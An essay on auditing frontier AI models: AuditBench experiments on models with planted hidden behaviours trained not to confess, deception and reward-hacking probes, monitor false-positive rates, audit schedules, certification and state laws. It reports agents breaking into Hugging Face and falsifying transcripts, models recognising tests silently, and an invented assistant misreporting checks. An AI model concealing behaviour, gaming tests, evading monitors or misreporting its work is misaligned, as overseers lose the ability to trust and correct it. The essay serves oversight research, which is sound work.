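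### Comparing the tools

AuditBench is a larger experiment, and its results are less favourable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool, more than 11,000 in all.

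The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used another model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's replies. One gave the target raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target's training to conceal the behaviour had less effect.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, and the stronger version of this training penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive replies.

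| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Best black-box results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% with text completion |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% either way) | Modest gains |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% with text completion |
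| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | No tool more than 2.1 points better than chat alone |

White-box tools helped most with the models that were easiest to audit anyway, and slightly hurt audits of the models whose faults were best concealed. Steering models towards honesty was the worst method, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Some of the 8% for Sonnet 4.5 might also be an effect of the steering itself, which is a reason for caution about that result.

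White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this once in 16 attempts. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle, but also 15 times with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that was generous to Anthropic's researchers.

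A better investigator might get more from the same tools. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave the investigating agent a good clue, features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such clues. They tested only one base model, and faults planted deliberately may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

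AuditBench is also limited as evidence about white-box access in general because its tools didn't include gradient-based search or fine-tuning. It compares reading and steering activations with prompting. Together, AuditBench and Taylor and colleagues' game suggest that the best-supported reason to give auditors white-box access is to let them fine-tune the model, and that letting them read its activations has considerably less support. The best-performing black-box tools also require more than a customer's chat window, because the auditor has to write part of the model's response or run the model outside the chat format. A developer that cites these results to avoid white-box audits should at least let auditors do both.

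### What reading activations can establish

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. DeepMind's team announced this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's focus on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

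Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even a seemingly accurate monitor can be unreliable when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive replies but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 10 million replies, it will flag 90 deceptive ones and about 100,000 honest ones, so reviewers must examine more than a thousand flags, on average, to find one real case. The monitor is still useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, but it can't block replies by itself without disrupting the service.

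A narrower monitor may be easier to build. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing its task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says its probes can detect this behaviour in real time. Such a probe can run on every conversation, so it is a form of monitoring. An auditor could test it on known cases of cheating and honest work.

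Anthropic has also used text-producing tools before release. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one tool indicated that the model recognised more than 5% of cases as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so a reader of the transcripts would have missed this. But the tool gave the same indication for about 4% of ordinary conversations, so a result only slightly above 5% is weak evidence.

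The evidence from the incidents of summer 2026 is similarly mixed. Anthropic examined activations as well as transcripts from three of its four break-ins. In the most serious one, the activations gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Most of the stronger findings came from replaying the transcripts with changes, which doesn't require reading activations.

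A white-box finding of misconduct is stronger evidence than a clean result. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". If an auditor finds a feature for concealment and shows that suppressing it makes the model output a confession that can be checked, that is good evidence. If the auditor finds no such feature, it may be absent, or the tool may have missed it.

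### Why the same inspection twice tells nothing new

There is a simple objection to a second white-box audit. A model's activations depend only on its weights w and its input x:

a = g(w, x)

If a model's weights and input are the same in September as they were in March, its activations will be the same too, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Models give varied answers to the same question because they choose words at random after the activations have set the probabilities. An auditor who applies the same probe to the same inputs will therefore get the same scores and miss the same faults.

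Numbers make the point clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden fault. An audit finds the fault half the time when it exists, and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it doesn't. After a clean result, the chance that the fault exists is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

Repeating exactly the same procedure gives the auditor no new information, because the result is certain to be clean again and the chance remains 5.5%. If the auditor instead uses a different method that has the same accuracy but makes independent errors, a second clean result lowers the chance to about 3%, and a reported fault raises it to about 37%.

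A second inspection therefore needs something new: changed weights, inputs from real use, better methods or a changed surrounding system. Some of these are better reasons for it than others, as an invented example shows. An AI assistant opens companies' invoices, compares them with the orders, and reports whether they match. Before its release in March, an auditor wants to know whether it ever claims to have made a check that it hasn't. The auditor runs the assistant on 2,000 made-up jobs with a probe for deception. The probe flags 20 jobs, and the auditor reads them and finds that all are false alarms. The auditor returns in September for a second inspection.

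If the developer retrained the assistant in June to make it faster, the auditor has good reason to run the 2,000 jobs again. Suppose the probe now flags 150. Retraining may have taught the assistant to cut corners, or the old probe may not fit the new weights, so the auditor has to check the probe again before relying on it. Comparing the two versions directly could also help. One method for this is Diff Mining, which MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists among its May 2026 publications. It looks for words that reveal what fine-tuning has changed. In models with planted biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without guidance on where to look. This could provide useful leads, but an auditor who relied on it alone might miss most of the changes.

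Now suppose the weights are the same, but the auditor obtains 2,000 jobs from real customers, with their permission. The made-up jobs had at most ten invoices each, while some of the real ones have 300. The probe flags 90 jobs, mostly large ones. In many of these, the assistant stopped opening files halfway through and reported that it had checked them all. The assistant already had this weakness in March, and the new inputs exposed it. But the auditor could have found it more easily by comparing the assistant's reports with a log of the files it opened. The probe would be more useful for a claim that can't be checked against a log, such as the assistant's statement that it considered two readings of a contract.

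A new method could change how we should interpret old results. By September, the auditor has a tool that describes activations in words, and applies it to the jobs from March. In 1,900 of the 2,000 jobs, the descriptions indicate that the assistant thought the invoices were made up. If that is right, only the other 100 jobs tested how it behaves when it believes the work is real. By the earlier formula, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.15% to 3%. The public should therefore have less confidence in the March audit, even though the assistant has not changed.

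Finally, in August the developer may have added a memory and a tool for paying invoices. Notes from earlier jobs and the description of the payment tool reach the model as text, so they change its activations even though its weights are the same. The sensible first step is a black-box test of whether the assistant pays invoices it shouldn't. The auditor might then examine the internals if the results are puzzling. If the developer had only added a filter that blocks replies containing bank details, the activations for any given input would be unchanged, because the filter would act after the model had finished, and inspecting them again would be pointless.

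Only retraining makes it hard to avoid inspecting the deployed model's weights again. An auditor can try new inputs or methods on any exact copy of the model. If the model's surroundings change, black-box tests should come first.

### Keeping the audited weights

A developer could therefore keep an exact copy of the weights that passed the audit and let auditors examine it again when they have better tools. Storing the copy is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires expensive computers, but only during the examination, and the public service can continue undisturbed.

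Unchanged weights, the basis of the same-weights objection, also make a later inspection easier. The same weights and inputs always produce the same activations, so an auditor with the saved weights and a complete transcript can recreate the activations later. This avoids recording them while the model is in use, which would take an enormous amount of space. The transcript has to include the developer's instructions, tool replies and the model's private reasoning. The developer also has to save any compressed copies, extra weights or steering vectors that were in use, or the auditor will reconstruct the wrong activations.

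One investigation already shows why this matters. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. According to METR's report, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't available to its own researchers either. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not rerun the main model to test an explanation. As far as Henry could find, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's activations.

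Later methods can reveal more about an existing model. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave an auditing agent a *natural language autoencoder* to inspect the company's hidden-objective model from 2025. This tool translates activations into text and checks the translation by trying to rebuild the activations from it. The agent identified the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of the training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders or black-box tools failed to do so. The translations sometimes contain invented details, so an auditor would have to confirm anything important by other means.

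These methods are also improving quickly. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce later. This gives a rough list of the concepts the model is using. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had improved it, mostly by discarding the noisiest data behind the estimates. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary, but an audit that used the best tools available in spring might already be worth repeating on the same weights.

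An archive has two main weaknesses. It contains only the versions that the developer saves, so a single copy from release day won't help with a fault that a later update introduced. An auditor may also find a fault too late to protect anyone, if most customers have moved to a newer model within a few months. The finding can still be a useful warning, because developers often reuse training data and methods, and the auditor can check newer models for the same fault.

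### What logs and black-box tests can answer

A sceptic may say that logs and black-box tests are enough once a model is in use. Google made a related argument to the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but AuditBench has since provided some evidence for a version of it, at least where the alternative is reading activations.

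Logs are the best evidence of what a model has done, how often, and to whom. After its first search for break-ins, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Examining the weights could not have established that. But the first search had missed one of the four, so the value of logs depends on whether someone has collected the right ones.

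Black-box tests can show what a model would do in different circumstances. When Anthropic added clues to Claude Opus 4.7's transcript that nobody had authorised its attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but in most replays it carried on. The original log alone could not have shown that its good behaviour was partly luck.

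These methods work less well when the evidence is a model's own account. According to Henry, METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of those it evaluated. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, and it later regretted relying so heavily on what they wrote. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, would have caught it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

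White-box methods are most useful for three questions that other methods leave unanswered. Fine-tuning can show whether a model has an ability that it doesn't display. Activations may show whether it recognised a test without mentioning it, or whether its stated reasons match what it was computing. The evidence for fine-tuning is fairly good, though it comes from a few artificial models. For the other two questions, the methods provide clues that an auditor has to check. A regulator who wants to know how often an assistant misreports invoices doesn't need white-box methods and should ask for the logs.

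### Models that anyone can inspect

Outsiders can carry out a white-box audit of an *open-weight* model after release without asking permission, because its developer publishes the weights. Both AuditBench and the AI Security Institute's game used open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their improved lens with a public browser demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model. When better methods are invented, researchers can also apply them to open models that have already been released.

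Outside researchers still lack much of what a full audit needs. Publishing a model's weights does not make its training data public, and the records of real use are scattered among the companies and individuals who run the model. Many of them also fine-tune it, so there may be thousands of versions in use, with different faults. A researcher who has studied the original thoroughly can still know little about the versions most people are using.

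The larger problem is that nobody can recall a published model. The developer can release a corrected version and hosting companies can add filters, but people who want to misuse the old version can keep it, and an audit's findings may help them. A report that one worked example restores a suppressed ability is useful to a developer before release, but after release malicious users can also learn from it what to try.

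Fine-tuning tests matter most before an open release, because users will then be able to do everything the auditor can. If the auditor can cheaply restore a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that somebody else will. Before release, the developer can still remove the ability more thoroughly or keep the weights private. Inspections after release are cheap and worth encouraging, but they mainly help to warn users and improve the next model.

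## How often audits should be repeated and what should trigger them

Repeating the same inspection of the same weights gives an auditor no new information, so when to audit again depends on how often something relevant changes and whether the auditor hears about it. Charnock and colleagues compare possible schedules for embedded assessments, and most of their reasoning applies equally to auditors who visit from outside, with or without white-box access.

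### Five schedules

Developers now mostly invite auditors *ad hoc*, when they see a reason to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) endorses letting developers decide, on the grounds that they can choose the times most likely to produce useful results. An ad hoc review is easy to arrange and suits a new kind of assessment, such as METR's first embedded review at Anthropic. But long gaps can follow, and each return visit may need a new agreement. A developer can also exploit the arrangement by inviting auditors only when it expects a good result.

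Under a *periodic* schedule, the auditor visits at fixed intervals, such as every three months. The auditor can compare results over time and check whether the developer has fixed earlier faults. However, both sides spend staff time even when little has changed, and the developer knows the date in advance, so it can tidy its documents, prepare its staff, and postpone a risky change until after the auditor leaves.

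*Event-triggered* audits follow a change or an incident. They send scarce auditors where they are most needed, and a narrow event may need only a brief, focused investigation. The two sides have to agree in advance on what counts as a trigger, and some triggers, such as a serious incident, come only after the harm. The main weakness is that often only the developer knows that something has happened. It can report late or not at all, or split one large change into several that each fall below the threshold.

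Unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. They let the auditor see ordinary conditions, and the possibility of a visit encourages good habits the rest of the time. At an AI company they would be expensive, because staff might have to pause a training run or arrange secure devices at short notice. A developer could also use security checks as an excuse to delay the auditor while it fixed problems. Charnock and colleagues note that surprise adds little when what is being inspected is hard to manipulate. For example, once an auditor has recorded a model's fingerprint, the developer can't alter the weights unnoticed before a visit. Surprise is more useful for checking agents' permissions, which a developer could tighten in an afternoon.

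With *continuous* assessment, evaluators stay inside the company. They can investigate a change as it happens and follow a repair until it works, and they don't have to learn the company's systems again for each audit. But the evaluators' organization has to commit staff permanently, and the developer has to protect its secrets from them every day. Company employees who want to avoid scrutiny can move awkward discussions to channels the evaluators can't see, and may also befriend the evaluators.

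Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. Where this isn't yet feasible because evaluators are scarce or the kind of assessment is new, they would accept periodic reviews with follow-ups after important events, as an interim step toward continuous assessment rather than an equivalent.

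The interim reviews would have no fixed end date, though they might have a maximum length. They would end when the evaluators had completed agreed tests or gathered enough evidence. A fixed period can be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site for their investigation at OpenAI but needed six, which was possible only because OpenAI agreed to further visits. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has a longer fixed term, with six people for four months, but it won't cover changes OpenAI makes after that.

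Continuous assessment would be excessive for most AI systems. Ema and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the depth and cost of an audit should depend on the risk. A yearly audit may be enough for a shop's customer-service chatbot. Charnock and colleagues concede that continuous assessment is hard to justify when a developer's systems change slowly, though they expect this to be uncommon at the leading companies.

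### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A simple model can show how much the interval between audits matters. It is only an illustration, with invented rates. Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average of r per month, and that an audit takes place every T months. The chance that nothing material has changed t months after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time for which the last audit describes the current system:

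(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The interval also affects how long a new fault survives. A fault appears, on average, halfway between two audits, so the next audit comes after T/2 months. If each audit finds the fault with probability p, it takes 1/p audits on average, which means 1/p − 1 further intervals after the first attempt. The mean delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The table gives the results for one material change a month and audits that find a fault half the time.

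| Interval between audits | Share of the time the last audit describes the current system | Mean delay before an audit finds a new fault |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 18 months |
| Three months | 32% | 4.5 months |
| One month | 63% | 1.5 months |

Even quarterly audits seem too infrequent. Cawley's figures suggest that most traffic goes to models less than two months old, so many customers would have switched models by the time a quarterly auditor found a typical fault. To describe the current system 90% of the time, the auditor would have to return about every six days. Quarterly audits describe it only 32% of the time, and about 12% if each report appears a month after the inspection.

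Findings about a model's internals may stay valid longer than findings about the product around it, because fewer changes affect them. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o about every ten weeks. If only retraining counted as a material change, a quarterly white-box audit would describe the current weights 56% of the time, and a yearly one 19%. An auditor could reasonably inspect the weights less often than the product.

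The delay formula assumes that misses are independent, so an audit is as likely to find a fault after three misses as on the first attempt. This is often false. An auditor may find half of all faults because each audit has an even chance of finding any given fault, or because the method always finds one half and always misses the other. Four audits would find 94% of faults in the first case and 50% in the second, where more audits would find no more. In the AI Security Institute's game, probes for deception didn't work at all on one of the guilty models, so running them weekly would not have helped. A schedule should therefore also require auditors to vary their methods.

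Event triggers do more than a shorter interval in this model, if the developer is honest. Let S be the share from the first formula and q the proportion of material changes that the developer reports. Suppose that each report brings an immediate audit of the whole system, in addition to the scheduled audits. The latest audit is then current if nothing has changed since the last scheduled one, or if the developer reported the most recent change. The share becomes

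S + q(1 − S)

With quarterly audits and 80% of changes reported, this figure is 86%. That takes about 14 audits a year, only two more than a monthly schedule, which achieves 63%. But the calculation assumes that the unreported changes are a random selection. If a developer concealed the 20% it least wanted examined, the calculation would still give 86%, which would be misleading.

Under Charnock and colleagues' recommendation, evaluators inside the company may learn of a change on the day it happens, but in the model a quarterly public report would still be out of date about two thirds of the time. The public has to rely on the evaluators to report urgent findings to a senior safety employee or the board, and on those people to act.

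### Which changes should count

Several proposals name events that should prompt new tests. Charnock and colleagues include big increases in capability, tool access or computing power at the time of use, as well as changes to monitoring. UK AISI adds longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and new ways for customers to fine-tune a model. It also recommends testing when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, even during training. Together with the earlier evidence on white-box methods, these proposals suggest a new audit, or part of one, when:

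- the developer retrains the model, or a model in training overtakes the best existing ones;
- the model gets new tools, wider permissions, a longer context window or more time to think;
- customers gain the ability to fine-tune it;
- the developer alters its monitoring, or a safeguard fails;
- the model causes or nearly causes serious harm;
- researchers find a better way to draw out abilities or inspect weights.

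Anyone can see when researchers publish a better inspection method, and customers will know whether they can fine-tune the model. Most other events that could trigger an audit are at first visible only inside the company. Only retraining and better inspection methods are strong reasons to inspect the weights again.

Numerical triggers leave less room for argument. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that teams in a government-led project report at regular intervals and each time they increase *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) by a set amount. A compute trigger works during training, when there may be no product to inspect, but it would miss changes that take little computing power, such as giving an existing model access to a company's payment system.

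For most of the other triggers, somebody has to decide whether a change is material. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, while AI auditors have not yet agreed on, for example, how large a change in capability should matter. The developer is an unreliable judge even when it acts in good faith. Anthropic did not expect its 100-word limit to make Claude Code worse, and OpenAI thought its sycophantic version of GPT-4o was fit for release.

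Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and evaluators agree on the triggers in advance. The developer would then notify the evaluators of each event, and together they would decide whether it needs a review and how broad the review should be. This can work while relations are good, but a developer that doesn't want a review can disagree. It would be safer for the developer to report everything on the agreed list without judging its importance, and for the auditor to decide which earlier findings depended on the thing that changed. The auditor is better placed to decide this because it made those findings.

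In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues take a similar approach to new uses of a model for privileged work inside the company. They want developers to report such uses even if the developers believe an earlier safety argument already covers the risk. They also warn that material changes may be frequent, which could tempt developers to rush their reports or fill them in badly. One remedy is to make the depth of a report proportional to the increase in capability or risk since the last one, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If little has changed, a quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the previous one.

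Even an honest developer with a good list of triggers needs some audits on fixed dates, because twenty small changes may each fall below the threshold for an audit and still add up to a very different system. In a scheduled audit, the auditor can also discover triggers that nobody reported.

### Audit results that expire

Brundage and colleagues address the problem of outdated audit results with *live certification*. Each certificate names the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the system, and states which changes would require another review. If one of these changes occurs, the certificate is not fully valid until that review is done. They cite aviation as a precedent, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements.

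They would also match the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the public service's behaviour continuously. This seems more sensible than one interval for everything, since a safety committee's membership changes less often than a system prompt.

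The depth of the original audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Treatment of later changes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically weeks, sometimes a few months; mostly black-box | None built in; conclusions have a "short half-life" | $300,000 to $600,000 |
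| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; grey-box | Some continuous monitoring, including checks that the deployed model is the one examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models | Extensive monitoring; certificates degrade automatically after material changes | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; weights, hardware and facilities | Constant verification, designed to work even if the company is cheating | Several million dollars a year |

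An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding remains true of those three weeks, but it becomes a less reliable guide to the current system with each update. At AAL-2, the auditor can use statistical signatures to confirm that the public is getting the audited model, which helps them notice some changes the developer hasn't reported.

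Full white-box access first appears at AAL-3, together with oversight lasting several years. The scheme therefore has no level for a single white-box audit before release, which the strongest argument for auditing only once would require. The levels measure confidence in the whole company, and an auditor who has seen every weight of one model in March may know nothing about the model that staff start using in April. Brundage and colleagues don't say that a single white-box audit would be worthless. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

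The cost estimates are also a reason to avoid frequent shallow audits. Twelve AAL-1 audits a year would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million, in the same range as a year of continuous oversight at AAL-3. Repeat audits might become cheaper as auditors reused their tests, but a company that needs monthly audits may still be better off hosting auditors permanently.

### Resident inspectors in other industries

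American rules for permanent inspection in meat production, nuclear power and banking vary in strictness. A slaughterhouse has to stop work if its federal inspector leaves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence only at institutions with assets above $500 billion.

Banking is probably the closest comparison. Bank examiners have to judge how a company manages risks that it understands better than they do, and the bank's practices can change without any visible sign. The size threshold is also a useful idea, since a government could require resident evaluators at the few developers with the most capable models and periodic audits at the rest.

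The comparison fails most clearly on legal power. The inspectors in these three industries work for the government, and a company can't negotiate their removal. Embedded evaluators at AI companies work under contracts that may favour the company. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, the terms allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

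There are also no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. An evaluator who finds that a model's reasoning has become harder to read has no rule to follow comparable to a meat inspector's rules for a diseased carcass, and the company may sincerely believe that the change doesn't matter.

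Physical presence is also less useful at an AI company than in a slaughterhouse, because an evaluator in OpenAI's office can't watch thousands of agents at work the way an inspector watches animals go past. METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Resident evaluators therefore need good access to logs and monitoring systems, and enough computing power to search them. The precedents support this continuous access to operations much better than they support repeated examination of the weights.

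### Staying independent

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may start to see its problems as its staff do. They may also hope for a job there, or worry that a harsh report will end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and financial auditors have similar rules.

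Rotating evaluators loses some of the knowledge that makes continuous assessment valuable. An evaluator who needs three months to learn a company's systems and leaves after a year spends a quarter of the posting learning. Replacing one member of a team at a time would help, but few people are qualified. Where rotation isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators' colleagues who work outside the developer review the findings periodically. This seems a good precaution even where rotation is possible, because people with no social ties to the safety team may find it easier to ask why a fault has gone unfixed for months.

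Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with than personal ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator without shares can still depend on the company for most of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If all of an audit firm's clients paid the same fees, it would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are few leading AI developers. The firm could also earn income from other work, but consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict.

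The AI Evaluator Forum would therefore exclude organisations that have other significant commercial business with the developer. Large consultancies may find this condition difficult to meet. Accenture, which helps businesses and governments deploy AI, is now one of Anthropic's evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The Forum also wants developers to host several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements. It wants funding to continue after an unflattering report, so that even an evaluator who has been on site for three years could still write one.

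## What laws and public commitments require before and after release

Resident evaluators and certificates that lapse after a change go well beyond what any law now requires. Laws that require outside auditors mostly call for a *compliance audit*, in which the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises or followed the law, for example by running its weapons tests before launch. In a model audit, the auditor tests the system itself. A company with a weak safety policy could pass a compliance audit while selling a dangerous model.

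No law or commitment in the table below requires anyone to inspect a model's weights or activations after release. The closest provision allows the European Commission to demand access to them but doesn't require it to.

| Instrument | When a check is due | Who does it | Access | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Independent auditor whom the developer hires | "Reasonably necessary" materials; no mention of weights | Public report; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
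| California SB 53 | Report at release; summaries of internal risk, by default every three months | Developer | None for outsiders | Fines up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Report at release, from 2027 | Developer | None for outsiders | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No date | Internal team, plus an outside auditor or evaluator | Unspecified | Board committee oversees repairs; no legal penalty |
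| New York City hiring law | Yearly | Independent auditor | Records of whom the tool selected | No pass mark; small fines for skipping the audit |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Usually the provider, sometimes an approved outside body | Outside body can reach the trained model as a last resort | No sale, or withdrawal; fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, with updates afterwards | Provider and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Can include activations and gradients | Commission can enforce the underlying law |
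| European Commission evaluation | Whenever the Commission decides | AI Office or experts it appoints | Up to weights and employee-level access | Restriction or withdrawal; fines up to 3% of turnover |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to a month before release | Federal government | Confidential | Participation is voluntary |
| UK government testing | By agreement | AI Security Institute | By agreement | No power to block a release |

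### Audits of the company

Illinois became the first American state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect in January 2027 and the yearly audits begin in January 2028.

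The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

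The access clause covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but doesn't mention model weights. The company may insist that the auditor read everything on its premises and take no notes. Suppose a framework promises that staff will fine-tune each new model to look for hidden abilities. An auditor could confirm this from the test records without access to the model. If the records looked suspicious, the auditor might argue that the weights had become reasonably necessary, and the company would reply that the Act provides only for an audit of compliance. The text could support either reading.

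The audit's timing is not tied to releases, so a company could launch a model in February and be audited in November. The company must write its own transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Its own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. OpenAI might well not have counted its sycophantic update of GPT-4o as substantial.

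The Act also lets the company set its own risk thresholds. Because the company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less. It can weaken the framework without anyone's permission, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The audit is still worth having, because a company that advertises safety tests it never ran will have to explain this to an auditor with access to its records. But the public won't learn from the audit whether the tests were any good unless the auditor volunteers an opinion.

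Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The break-in would therefore probably count only if the models had used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. Charnock and colleagues would have a much broader range of events trigger a review, and in Illinois even a reported incident doesn't trigger an extra audit.

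California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came before the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that Illinois's outside audit has "no analog in California or New York law". In those two states, developers assess their own models and report their findings to the government and the public.

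California moved first on internal deployment. Large developers there must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Illinois adopted the same rule and exempts the summaries from public-records requests. This duty recurs more often than any other in the state laws, and it can cover a model months before its release. The summaries are entirely self-reported, though an Illinois auditor could later check whether a company sent them.

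Other state measures concern who may call themselves an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three of them. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. In California, SB 813 would have working groups draw up standards for auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bans unregistered people from offering AI audits. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the California bills. These measures may improve the quality of audits, but they don't specify when any particular model must be audited.

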